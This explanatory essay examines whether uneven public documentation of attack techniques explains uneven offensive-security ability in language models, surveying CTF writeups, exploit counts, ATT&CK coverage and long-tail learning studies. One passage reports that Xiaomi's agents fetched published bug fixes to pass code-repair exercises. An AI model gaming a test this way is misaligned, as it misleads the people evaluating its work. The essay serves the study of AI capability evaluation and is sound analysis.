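# Does uneven public documentation of attack techniques shape what language models can offer attackers?

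## What is being asked, and what would settle it?

Large language models learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Since about 2023, researchers have been testing how well these models can attack computer systems, which practitioners call offensive security. Models do well on some kinds of attack task and badly on others. Public documentation is also uneven, with thousands of tutorials, code samples and worked solutions for some techniques and almost nothing for others. This uneven documentation may explain the uneven performance. If so, a developer could weaken a model's attacking skills by leaving certain documents out of its training data, and an analyst could forecast those skills by counting what has been published about each technique.

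A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner never intended, and an *exploit* is working code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a piece by the research organisation Epoch AI on Anthropic's Mythos models, treats finding the flaw and building the exploit as separate abilities, and an attacker needs both. Known vulnerabilities get an entry, a *CVE*, in a public catalogue. Much of the testing uses *capture-the-flag challenges* (CTFs), puzzles in which the solver exploits a planted weakness to recover a hidden string, the flag. Players often publish a *writeup*, an account of how they solved the challenge. The word also covers public accounts of exploiting real flaws.

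In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) followed the 2025–26 season and found that models could reliably solve most of the standard challenges in attacking compiled programs but still struggled with some narrower kinds. They argue that players have written up the standard challenges most thoroughly because these are the most common, and that "write-ups are exactly what a model trains on". That may well be right, but the common challenges may simply be easier. The four Warwick researchers drew on their own play, published benchmarks and three interviews, and had no way to hold difficulty fixed. Some failures can also be explained without reference to documentation. At one event the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI, and the remaining three involved a file too big for the tools, a physical games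 console, and persuading the organisers in person.

### How public material reaches a model

Public documentation most obviously reaches a model through its training text. Developers train a model in stages. *Pretraining* uses a massive and varied body of text. *Mid-training* uses selected material, such as code and mathematics, mixed with general text. *Post-training* then adjusts the model on a collection that is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining text and narrower in topic. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses these definitions, but usage varies. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens (word fragments, or their equivalent for images and sound) from sources including web pages, books, academic papers and code. A collection that large can include a writeup from the open web without anyone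 having chosen it. The training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the *knowledge cutoff*. When the data includes the tasks of a later test, or their solutions, researchers call this *contamination*.

*Reinforcement learning*, usually a part of post-training, works by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores, so nobody has to supply a written solution. Xiaomi used it on security tasks. The model gets a real software project with a description of a known bug, and has to construct an input that triggers the bug. A simple rule then compares the type and location of the resulting crash with those of the recorded one. The exercises come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, which offers tens of thousands of confirmed cases, so public material still matters here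 as a source of exercises. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) uses generated cryptography challenges instead of recorded bugs. A program produces them from 50 families, with new parameters each time, so no writeup of a particular challenge can exist beforehand, though many may exist about its family.

It is uncertain how far practice through reinforcement learning can replace reading about a skill in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on computer-generated arithmetic problems set in two kinds of story. They varied how often the second kind appeared in pretraining, using only its simplest problems, and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on both kinds. Models failed to carry the skill over to the second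 kind when it made up none or 0.1 percent of pretraining, but succeeded at 1 percent, even on the hardest problems. These models had only 100 million parameters, and arithmetic is very different from breaking into software. If something similar holds for attack techniques, though, a small amount of documentation would be essential, and further tutorials beyond that threshold would add almost nothing.

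A model can also read documents while it is being used. Developers often run models as *agents*, which use tools and act over many steps. An agent can search the web or open documents that the user supplies. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities with four levels of help. At the lowest level, the agent gets only the program's source code. Further levels add a description of the flaw, then a trace of the crash, then the developers' fix. Because the model stays the same, a difference in success between levels comes from the information it is given. Reading can also spoil a test. In ordinary code-repair exercises, Xiaomi's agents fetched the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair, and the company's remedies included cutting off their network access.

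### Three explanations

The *documentation hypothesis* is that models are strong at attack techniques that people write about a great deal and weak at the rest, regardless of how difficult the techniques are. Testing it requires measuring *documentation density*, the amount of public text and code about a technique. Researchers usually estimate density by counting documents, which has its own problems.

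The strong form of the hypothesis is that documentation density explains the gaps. A model would then have about equal trouble with two equally documented techniques, even if one takes a human expert ten minutes and the other a week. The weak form is only that density helps, other things being equal. Few people would dispute this, since a model that had read nothing about computers could hardly attack one. The disagreement is over how much density explains after accounting for other causes.

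The most obvious alternative explanation is *inherent difficulty*. Some attacks take many steps, tolerate no errors, or require reasoning that goes beyond a familiar pattern. The number of steps alone can make a large difference. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and one wrong step ruins the attempt, it completes a ten-step task about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power) and a forty-step task about 13 percent of the time. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, the forty-step figure rises to 67 percent, with no new documentation. This calculation is crude because real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, but it shows that a model can do much worse on one task than another even if it has read as much about both.

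Difficulty is hard to measure separately from documentation. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, graded each challenge's difficulty by its score relative to the highest score in the same competition. Many competitions lower a challenge's score as more teams solve it, and teams read writeups too, so a well-known trick will look easy partly because it is well known. Documentation can also depend on difficulty. Macaulay and colleagues point to attacks on web browsers, which are among the hardest things human players do but which models handle unexpectedly well. Browsers attract heavily funded research that gets written up. This case suggests that documentation explains models' performance better than difficulty for humans does, although anyone can also run and test browsers automatically, which could help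 explain the result.

This last point belongs to the less familiar rival explanation, *ease of checking*. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is more verifiable if everyone agrees on what counts as a solution, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks real quality closely, and better attempts earn higher scores. Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, described it as the extent to which an AI can "practice" something, which requires being able to start over, make many attempts and get a reward. Much of software exploitation fits, because it is easy to check whether a program crashed. An attack whose effect shows only after weeks, or only in physical equipment, fits badly. The explanation has more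 trouble with differences among CTFs, because every challenge has the same automatic check, a flag. Those differences would have to come from feedback along the way, or from which kinds of challenge the developers chose for practice.

For software bugs, the explanations mostly predict the same results, which makes them hard to tell apart. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), the security researcher Thomas Ptacek expects agents to take over most of the work of finding and exploiting flaws because models have absorbed the whole library of documented bug classes, the work is a search problem that suits them, and every attempt has a testable outcome. The best vulnerability researcher Ptacek knows accepted that agents would find new flaws nearly everywhere, but attributed this to "variations on well-documented themes". This researcher added that practitioners have never documented many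 of their techniques, and that it remains to be seen whether agents can reinvent any of them. Both readings fit the agents' successes and differ only about the undocumented techniques.

### Two meanings of "documented", and two of "can do"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating two kinds of documentation. *Task-level documentation* is a published solution to the exact task a model is tested on. *Technique-level documentation* is published material about the general technique that the task requires. A model's training data may contain no solution to a particular challenge but hundreds of accounts of similar ones.

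Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of material act differently. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated which of 5 million pretraining documents most influenced the answers of two models. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared there, and the influential documents tended to show a procedure, such as a formula or code for a similar problem. The mathematics was simple, and the method only approximates the effect of retraining without a document. Still, the analogy to security is fairly direct, because a good tutorial helps with a whole family of tasks while a leaked solution helps with only one.

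Benchmark designers worry mostly about leaked solutions. *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, requires more than capturing the flag. A second AI system checks the agent's steps to see whether it used the intended vulnerability or took a shortcut, such as reproducing a known public exploit. This is a sensible control for task-level documentation but not for technique-level documentation. A clean result on such a test therefore doesn't prove that public writing has no effect.

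Knowing about a technique is also different from carrying it out. Ji and colleagues turned 1,084 writeups into 1,996 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions without the options. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 88 percent right with options and 51 percent without. Part of that drop comes from losing lucky guesses, and five undergraduate CTF players showed a similar drop on a sample, from 63 percent to 33. Completing whole challenges was harder still. In the earlier studies that Ji and colleagues reviewed, models solved no more than 30 percent of even the simpler challenges, often because a tool was missing or because they could not debug their own scripts. Those scores are out of date, but the distinction still matters. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), the institute's tests have moved since 2023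 from chat questions to CTFs and then to multi-step simulated attacks.

Public writeups may greatly improve what models know about attack techniques but do much less to improve their ability to carry them out. If so, a study that quizzes models will correctly find that documentation has a strong effect, and a study that has them attack a simulated network will correctly find a weak one.

### What each explanation predicts

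Four kinds of evidence could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers can test a model on tasks that appeared after its knowledge cutoff, or test models in fields with little public documentation. They can also train a model without attack text and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained with it (*data filtering*). Finally, they can test new models released while the public record stays roughly the same.

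| Test | Documentation, strong form | Documentation, weak form | Inherent difficulty | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks after the cutoff | Sharp drop if task-level text does the work; no drop on well-covered techniques if technique-level text does | Small drop or none | No drop once old and new tasks match in difficulty | No drop on kinds of task the model has practised |
| Thinly documented fields | Poor results even on easy tasks | Somewhat worse than on equally hard tasks elsewhere | Same results as on equally hard tasks elsewhere | Good results wherever automatic scoring allows practice |
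| Attack text removed from training | Large loss on the techniques removed | Some loss, which reasoning or practice can partly make up | Little loss in execution, because general skill remains | Little loss if practice tasks remain |
| New models, same public record | Little change in the gaps | Gains everywhere, with smaller gaps remaining | Gains spread from short tasks to long ones in every field | Gains gather where programs can score attempts |

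Each of these tests has a weakness. For the cutoff test, Wang and colleagues compared each model's success on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its cutoff, including only models with more than 50 later vulnerabilities. The groups were still uneven. One model had 1,419 vulnerabilities before its cutoff and 88 after, and with so few later cases the test could easily miss a moderate difference. Thinly documented fields also tend to lack practice environments and automatic checks, so failure there is consistent with every column of the table, while success would be much more informative.

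Removing attack material from the training data comes closest to a proper experiment, because the researcher changes only one thing. But filtering leaves in the ordinary programming knowledge that attacks rely on, and an agent with web access can read what its training left out. *Unlearning*, which means changing a finished model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills, is related but messier, because if the skill survives, the method may be at fault rather than the hypothesis.

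Evidence from new models is the easiest to find but may be the hardest to interpret. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's new general-purpose model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained it on security-related tasks, and the skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. This seems to support an explanation based on general ability and task difficulty, but it doesn't rule out a role for documentation, because the pretraining data could still have included attack writeups. Coding also includes many tasks that a program can score.

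The strong form of the documentation hypothesis is easier to refute than the weak form. A single model would refute it if it did as well in a thinly documented field as on equally hard and equally checkable tasks in a well-documented one, without looking anything up. Testing the weak form requires measuring the density of documentation, then estimating how much success changes with density when difficulty and ease of checking are held constant.

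## How uneven is the public record of attack techniques?

Estimates of how much is published about each attack technique rely mostly on counts that researchers made for other reasons, such as helping defenders decide which flaws to fix first. All the counts show that publication is very uneven, but they differ on how uneven, largely because some researchers counted exploit code, some bug reports and others mentions in accounts of real attacks.

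### Who publishes, and why

CTF players post many of their writeups on CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions. Ji and colleagues collected more than 10,000 writeups there, from over 700 competitions in five years. They kept only about a tenth for their quiz, requiring at least 30 lines of text and a description of the challenge, and discarding writeups with images or outside links. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 6,188 writeups on 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions to train models. Coverage also varies by subject. About a third of the questions in Ji and colleagues' quiz were about cryptography, roughly five times as many as in the smallest category. The writeups also lean towards compact puzzles, because players have to be able to solve a challenge during the event, which often lasts a single weekend.

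Bug hunters and software developers publish *proofs of concept* (PoCs), short demonstrations that a flaw is real. For *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 470,921 PoC reports from 13 platforms. More than half came from two bug trackers, where people report faults for developers to fix. One is run by the software company Red Hat and the other by the PHP programming language project.

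Some people who publish exploits probably want credit. Exploit-DB, a community archive, was the main outlet for exploits between 2006 and 2010, but GitHub, a code-hosting site, has been since 2018. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, suspect that authors moved because GitHub doesn't make them wait for a review and shows their work on their own profiles. Tool authors then select some of these exploits and clean them up. Metasploit, a toolkit for security professionals, offers 2,628 exploits in a uniform format, compared with 46,991 in Exploit-DB.

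Academics produce much less, at least on some subjects. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found 81 papers on using AI for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The field is growing quickly, with 2 papers in 2023 and 37 in 2025.

Security vendors and incident responders write up real attacks, partly to warn others and partly to advertise their expertise. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) covers 667 such reports from 2008 to 2022. Five companies published 66 of the 161 reports in a random sample. Governments were the most common targets in the sample, followed by the energy and defence sectors. The public record of real attacks therefore depends heavily on which victims a few companies work with and which attackers they follow.

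### What stays private

Governments rarely publish their own attack tools, and criminals and exploit brokers lose money when a technique becomes known. Unpublished techniques are hard to count, but there is some evidence of them. In *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, Condon, Baines and Black (2026) examined flaws from 2025 that ransomware groups had used to extort victims. A third of these flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, and the researchers conclude that the groups are keeping their methods private.

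Some attacks stay secret much longer. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a study in which Bilge and Dumitras searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. Once the flaws became public, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The 18 flaws include only cases that eventually came to light, so the average is a poor guide to attacks that nobody has discovered.

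Defenders also withhold information. Dang and colleagues note that vendors may withhold a PoC because they cannot fix the flaw quickly. Victims often keep the details of incidents private. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which analysed more than a million security events from companies. The companies chose which optional fields to fill in, including the region of the attack. The data also covers only detected events, so techniques that evade detection well will look rarer than they are.

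Access to the target also matters. Of the ten flaws from 2025 with the most public exploits, eight were in open-source software, which anyone can download and study. Condon and colleagues report that state-linked and ransomware groups most often targeted enterprise software instead. Dang and colleagues compared the ten open-source and ten closed-source products with the most CVEs, and found that on average 20 percent of the flaws in the open-source products had a PoC, against 11 percent in the closed-source ones. Access is not the only factor, though, since some open-source products had PoCs for almost none of their flaws, while Apple's closed-source iOS had them for 19 percent. Physical equipment that few people own is even harder to study, and Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023) lists a lack of reporting on industrial control systems among the problems analysts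 face.

### How many known flaws have a public exploit?

Published figures for the share of CVEs with public exploit material run from under 3 percent to 26 percent.

| Source | CVEs considered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues, as reported in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* | 75,807 | Public exploit code | 4.2% |
| Akhoundali and colleagues | 332,590, from 1999 to February 2026 | A GitHub repository naming between one and ten CVEs | 2.5% |
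| Dang and colleagues | 234,982, up to July 2024 | A PoC report on any of 13 platforms | 21.1% |
| Condon and colleagues | 40,085 with 2025 identifiers | Exploit code or exploit details | 26% |

The GitHub figure is low because it comes from a single site and leaves out repositories that collect exploits for many flaws. Dang and colleagues searched more widely and included bug trackers. The highest figure, 26 percent, covers only 2025, and Condon and colleagues attribute much of that year's growth to AI-assisted code. Their employer, VulnCheck (2026), adds that much of the AI-generated code does not work or is fake. The share with usable public exploits that year is therefore probably well below 26 percent.

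Even among flaws with public exploits, the number of exploits varies widely. About half of the flaws in Dang and colleagues' collection had exactly one PoC, and 0.6 percent had more than ten. In 2025 the average was about 1.4 exploits per covered flaw, but one flaw in a popular web framework drew 236 in its first four weeks. Coverage also varied by type of flaw, from 10.3 to 43.8 percent among 25 types that a standard list ranks as the most dangerous.

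These figures mostly measure task-level documentation, because an exploit for one CVE solves one particular problem. At least three-quarters of known flaws have no public exploit, but that does not mean three-quarters of techniques are undocumented, because a flaw with no exploit of its own may still belong to a type that thousands of tutorials explain. The differences between types are more relevant to the documentation hypothesis, though even the worst-covered type on the list had PoCs for a tenth of its flaws, which can add up to a lot of text across thousands of flaws.

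### How concentrated are accounts of real attacks?

Figures on individual techniques usually rely on *ATT&CK*, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour. It lists the goals attackers pursue inside a victim's systems, the techniques they use for each goal, and sub-techniques. Analysts produce these figures by matching sentences in incident reports to catalogue entries and counting the matches.

In the 667 reports that *Attackers reveal their arsenal* covers, 60 of the 594 techniques and sub-techniques (about 10 percent) received 66.2 percent of all mentions, and another 142 received none. Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, found a similar pattern in 83 newer reports from a single publisher. Ten techniques accounted for about half of the 2,028 labels, and only 114 of the 211 possible techniques appeared.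 The Gini coefficient was 0.693, on a scale where 0 means every technique gets equal coverage and values near 1 mean a single technique gets almost all of it. That figure appears to include only the 114 techniques that occurred. If the other 97 count as zeros, it rises to about 0.83.

*A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025), which covers state-linked and other advanced groups, reports a much flatter distribution, in which the top ten techniques make up only 22.5 percent of instances. Part of the gap comes from the method. Ryan and colleagues labelled individual sentences, so a technique that an author discusses at length counts many times, and they ignored sub-techniques. The study of advanced groups used the ATT&CK identifiers listed in reports, and only 11.6 percent of its reports listed any. Authors who add identifiers may well record minor techniques more thoroughly.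 Advanced groups may also use a wider range of methods. We can't tell from these two studies which of these matters most, so "ten techniques make up half of the record" is too strong as a general claim.

Some of the gaps also come from the catalogue itself. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) reports that only 53.7 percent of ATT&CK techniques appear in any attacking group's profile. But when its researchers searched 920 of the reports that MITRE cites, they found 470 distinct technique identifiers in just 122 of them, more than the 451 that MITRE had recorded for all its groups. The people maintaining the profiles had missed some of the public information. The gaps are larger for sub-techniques. Cyentia compared several public sources and found that a third of the techniques and 85 percent of the sub-techniques appeared in none of them.

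More fundamentally, ATT&CK cannot reliably show which techniques are missing from the public record. Its main source is public threat intelligence and incident reporting, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A technique that nobody has described in public will usually have no entry, so it cannot show up as a gap. Counts based on the catalogue therefore compare well-documented techniques with less-documented ones and leave out those that are completely private.

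Incident reports can also mention that an attacker used a technique, often in a single sentence, without explaining how it works. A technique can be rare in these reports and common in tutorials, or the reverse. Incident reports are probably a worse guide than writeups and code to what a model could have learned.

### Ways of estimating density

The simplest method is to count documents about each technique, but duplicates complicate the count. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* merged reports that seemed to describe the same attack, which cut its collection from about 920 to 667. Merging makes sense for counting attacks but may be wrong for estimating what a model was trained on, since five accounts of one attack give the model five chances to learn about it. Counting every copy would also be wrong, because developers often remove near-identical documents before training. The study also accepted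 only English reports, while models train on many languages.

The public record is also poorly labeled. Only 18.5 percent of the PoC reports that Dang and colleagues collected carried a CVE identifier, so a search by identifier would miss the rest. Some authors publish before the identifier exists and never add it later, and some flaws never get one. Old archives also disappear. The American government's vulnerability database still has 11,222 links to one site that is no longer maintained. A model's training data may include pages from that site that researchers can no longer count.

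Public documents also vary in how much they teach. Dang and colleagues had security researchers try to reproduce 150 flaws from their public reports. The researchers succeeded directly with 42 (28 percent), and reached 78.7 percent only after combining sources and filling in missing steps themselves. Zhuo and colleagues found that many CTF writeups listed on CTFtime contained little more than a link to another website or an abandoned repository, and they excluded writeups shorter than 1,000 characters.

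Counting code repositories is faster and easier to repeat. Akhoundali and colleagues checked 200 of their repositories by hand and estimated the noise at 1 percent. However, they were measuring interest in a flaw, so they included scanners, patches and repositories without working code. A count of public attack instructions would need a stricter definition and would be smaller. The scope of a study also affects its counts. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) counts 14,933 PoCs for 7,031 CVEs in four public sources, but leaves out flaws in hardware, mobile devices and niche operating systems. A low count for those fields in such a dataset would reflect the study's design.

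A third approach is to search the training text. Some developers release their pretraining collections, and researchers can search these for a technique's name or for passages with a similar meaning. For a model trained on such a collection, this is the closest available measure of what its training data contained about the technique. However, a search for the name counts news stories and warnings alongside instructions, and misses text that explains the technique without naming it.

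The larger difficulty is that the companies with the most capable models do not publish their training data. Even Xiaomi's relatively open report on MiMo-V2.6 names only broad kinds of source, so readers cannot tell how many exploit writeups the data included. Developers may also license private text, repeat sources they consider valuable and filter out others. An open collection can stand in for the undisclosed ones only if developers have drawn on the web in roughly similar ways. That is plausible for famous, widely documented techniques but much less safe for rare ones, because a single licensed archive could increase the count severalfold.

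### Why density is not random

People choose which techniques to write about, so an analyst who compares models' success on well-documented and poorly documented techniques can't simply attribute the difference to documentation. Dang and colleagues found that the best-covered types of flaw tended to be easy to exploit and serious in their effects, with repeatable patterns and a lot of existing research. Coverage also rose with severity, from 4 percent for the mildest flaws to 14 percent for the most severe on the newer of two scoring scales. Easy techniques are simpler to teach, and beginners can write about them.

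The resulting error is easy to see in a simple model. Suppose a model's success on a technique equals *a* + *b* × density + *c* × difficulty, where *c* is negative because harder techniques lower success. An analyst who ignores difficulty and fits success to density alone will estimate the effect of density as

*b* + *c* × cov(density, difficulty) / var(density).

If people write more about easy techniques, the covariance is negative and the added term is positive. Density will then seem to help even if its true effect, *b*, is zero.

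Prestige can instead lead to difficult attacks being well documented, as in Macaulay and colleagues' example of web browsers. In a sample with many targets like this, documentation density and difficulty rise together, and the same calculation makes documentation look less useful than it is. A raw correlation could therefore overstate or understate the usefulness of documentation, depending on which techniques an analyst includes.

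Dang and colleagues suggest that some types of flaw have few PoCs because their effects are uncertain, or because each case depends on a particular system's settings. A flaw with an obvious effect is easier to demonstrate in public, and it is also easier to use in reinforcement learning, where a program has to recognise success. Controlling only for difficulty would not remove this link between public documentation and suitability for reinforcement learning.

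Since AI tools began writing exploits, model capability may also affect the density of public documentation. People will publish the most AI-written code for the kinds of flaw that models already handle well, which raises the density for those kinds. This could partly explain a correlation between density and capability in 2025 or 2026. An analyst could avoid most of the problem by counting only documents from before 2023, but would then miss everything published about newer techniques.

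## Does a model learn more about what is written about more?

Researchers outside security have tested the effect of documentation more directly. Some used models whose training text is public and counted the documents on a subject. In a few cases, they also removed those documents and trained a model again. Much of this work concerns the *long tail*, the huge number of subjects that each appear rarely in a collection of text.

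### Facts and the documents that contain them

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each quiz question. For a question about the city where Dante was born, any document that mentioned both Dante and Florence counted as relevant. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and over 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

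The counts are rough. When the researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something useful.

Models might do worse on obscure subjects because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and the people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. That is some evidence against this explanation, but the people were tested on reading, whereas the models had to answer from memory.

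Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a public web collection, then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The two models did about equally badly on questions that had few. So the documents probably caused the higher accuracy. But the deletion removed about 30 percent of the collection, and some of the drop in accuracy may come from losing other material about the same people and places.

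Kandpal and colleagues also compared five public text collections and found that they largely agreed on which questions had many relevant documents and which had few (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). This agreement makes it more reasonable to use an open collection as a stand-in for an undisclosed one. But the researchers had dropped questions with no relevant documents, so we can infer little from it about subjects that one collection covers and another omits.

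### What a tenfold increase buys

Accuracy in these experiments rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of documents, which researchers call a *log-linear* relation:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of documents and *b* is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 15 and *b* is 10. (BLOOM's average gain was also about 10 points per tenfold increase.) A model would then get 25 percent of questions right with 10 documents and 35 percent with 100, so the 90 extra documents would add 10 points. With 10,000 documents it would get 55 percent right, and another 100 would add about 0.04 points.

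The same formula implies that deleting 9,000 of the 10,000 documents would lower accuracy by only 10 points, and deleting 9,900 would lower it by 20. If attack techniques behave like this, a filter that removes most of the writing on a popular technique would only slightly reduce a model's knowledge of it. This estimate is tentative, because Kandpal and colleagues deleted all the relevant documents and did not test partial deletion. The formula also fails at the extremes, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent and zero has no logarithm.

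The clearest evidence for a log-linear relation comes from models that connect images and text. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 34 such models and five training datasets. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in the training images and captions. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency came with roughly the same gain in performance on that concept. The pattern held when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in models trained only on computer-generated images.

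The researchers then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts. All 40 models did worse on it than on a standard image test, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap seemed to narrow with larger models. Some of the rare concepts were animal species, such as the wormsnake, that are probably hard to tell apart from related species, so rarity may not account for the whole drop.

### Rare facts in newer models

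In 2022, larger models seemed an impractical solution. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They found that giving models relevant text was much more practical. When they gave a model a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, its disadvantage on rare facts disappeared. An ordinary search tool that supplied three paragraphs also helped a lot, especially on questions about the rarest facts. So for facts, one document that a model can find while working may replace thousands that it would otherwise have needed in training.

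Newer models also remember more. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tried to separate storing a fact from recalling it. They tested storage by showing a model the original passage up to the answer and checking whether it could supply the answer. They tested recall by asking about the fact in different wordings and in both directions.

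The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 percent of those from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth. Its recall was much less even, at 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3 percent of the obscure ones. Letting the model reason at length before answering narrowed this gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

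The frequency effect that Kandpal and colleagues found therefore still appears in recent models, but for partly different reasons. Older and smaller models often never stored rare facts, while the best recent ones have usually stored them but sometimes fail to retrieve them. The forecast of 10¹⁸ parameters now looks far too pessimistic, although the two studies can't be compared exactly because they define rarity differently. Calderon and colleagues measured popularity by page views, and every fact they tested had at least a Wikipedia page, which developers probably included in training. A detail that appears only on one abandoned website is much rarer than anything in their test.

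Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) likewise conclude in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare and specialised knowledge. Adding such knowledge later may also be difficult. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes experiments in which existing models were trained further on documents with updated facts. How often a place or other entity appeared was the best predictor of whether a model learned the new facts about it. Models learned facts about common entities but later partly lost them. They learned little about rare entities, and nothing at all about several of them.

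### Facts and procedures

Attacking a computer system requires both facts, such as which versions of a program have a flaw, and procedures. Arithmetic is a simple example of a procedure, and early evidence suggested that frequency mattered there too. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to multiply pairs of numbers. After seeing two worked examples, it got 36 percent right overall. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the tenth of numbers that appeared most often in its training data than on the tenth that appeared least often. Even between problems with 24 and problems with 23, accuracy differed by more than 20 points.

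A model that had properly learned to multiply would do about equally well with any of these numbers. Common numbers are often round, though, and multiplying by 20 is easier than multiplying by 23. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. They also found that the gap vanished when the model converted decades to years after seeing eight examples. It did this almost perfectly, presumably because adding a zero is so simple.

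Ruis and colleagues, whose comparison of factual and mathematical questions came up earlier, approached the problem from the training data. Ideally, one would measure a document's influence by deleting it, training the model again and comparing the answers. Doing this for millions of documents would cost far too much, so they estimated the result with *influence functions*, a method from statistics:

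influence of document *x* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

In this formula, *L*(*x*) is the model's prediction error on the document, and *f* is the log-probability the model gives to a particular answer. The symbol ∇ denotes the direction and rate at which a quantity changes with the model's parameters. *H* describes how the slope of the overall training error changes around the trained parameters. The term −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*x*) estimates how the parameters would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇*f* shows whether this shift would make the answer more or less likely.

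For a model with billions of parameters, *H* is too large to compute. The researchers approximated it from 100,000 documents, treated the model's layers as independent and considered only some of the parameters. They also ignored any training after pretraining. As a check, they removed documents with high influence scores from a smaller, later training set and trained the model again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. This is good evidence that the scores reflect real influence, but it doesn't directly test the pretraining estimates.

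For procedures, a document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence answers to other slope questions in the same way, whereas answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. The models also relied less on any single document when reasoning than when answering factual questions.

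Ruis and colleagues had only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained documents with the answers to many of the arithmetic steps, and those documents had little influence. Their reasoning seems right for such simple mathematics, but it is less clear that it holds for a procedure that only a handful of documents describe.

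If attack procedures work the same way, a model may be able to learn a technique that has few writeups when that technique shares most of its steps with one that has thousands.

A model's answers can depend both on how often it has seen something and on a procedure it has learned. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country they had seen more often. Many then picked by position in the question for a while, and some of them later learned to compare the actual sizes. When the researchers changed the training text so that countries appeared about equally often, the early bias weakened and the correct method emerged sooner, which is direct evidence that uneven coverage causes the bias.

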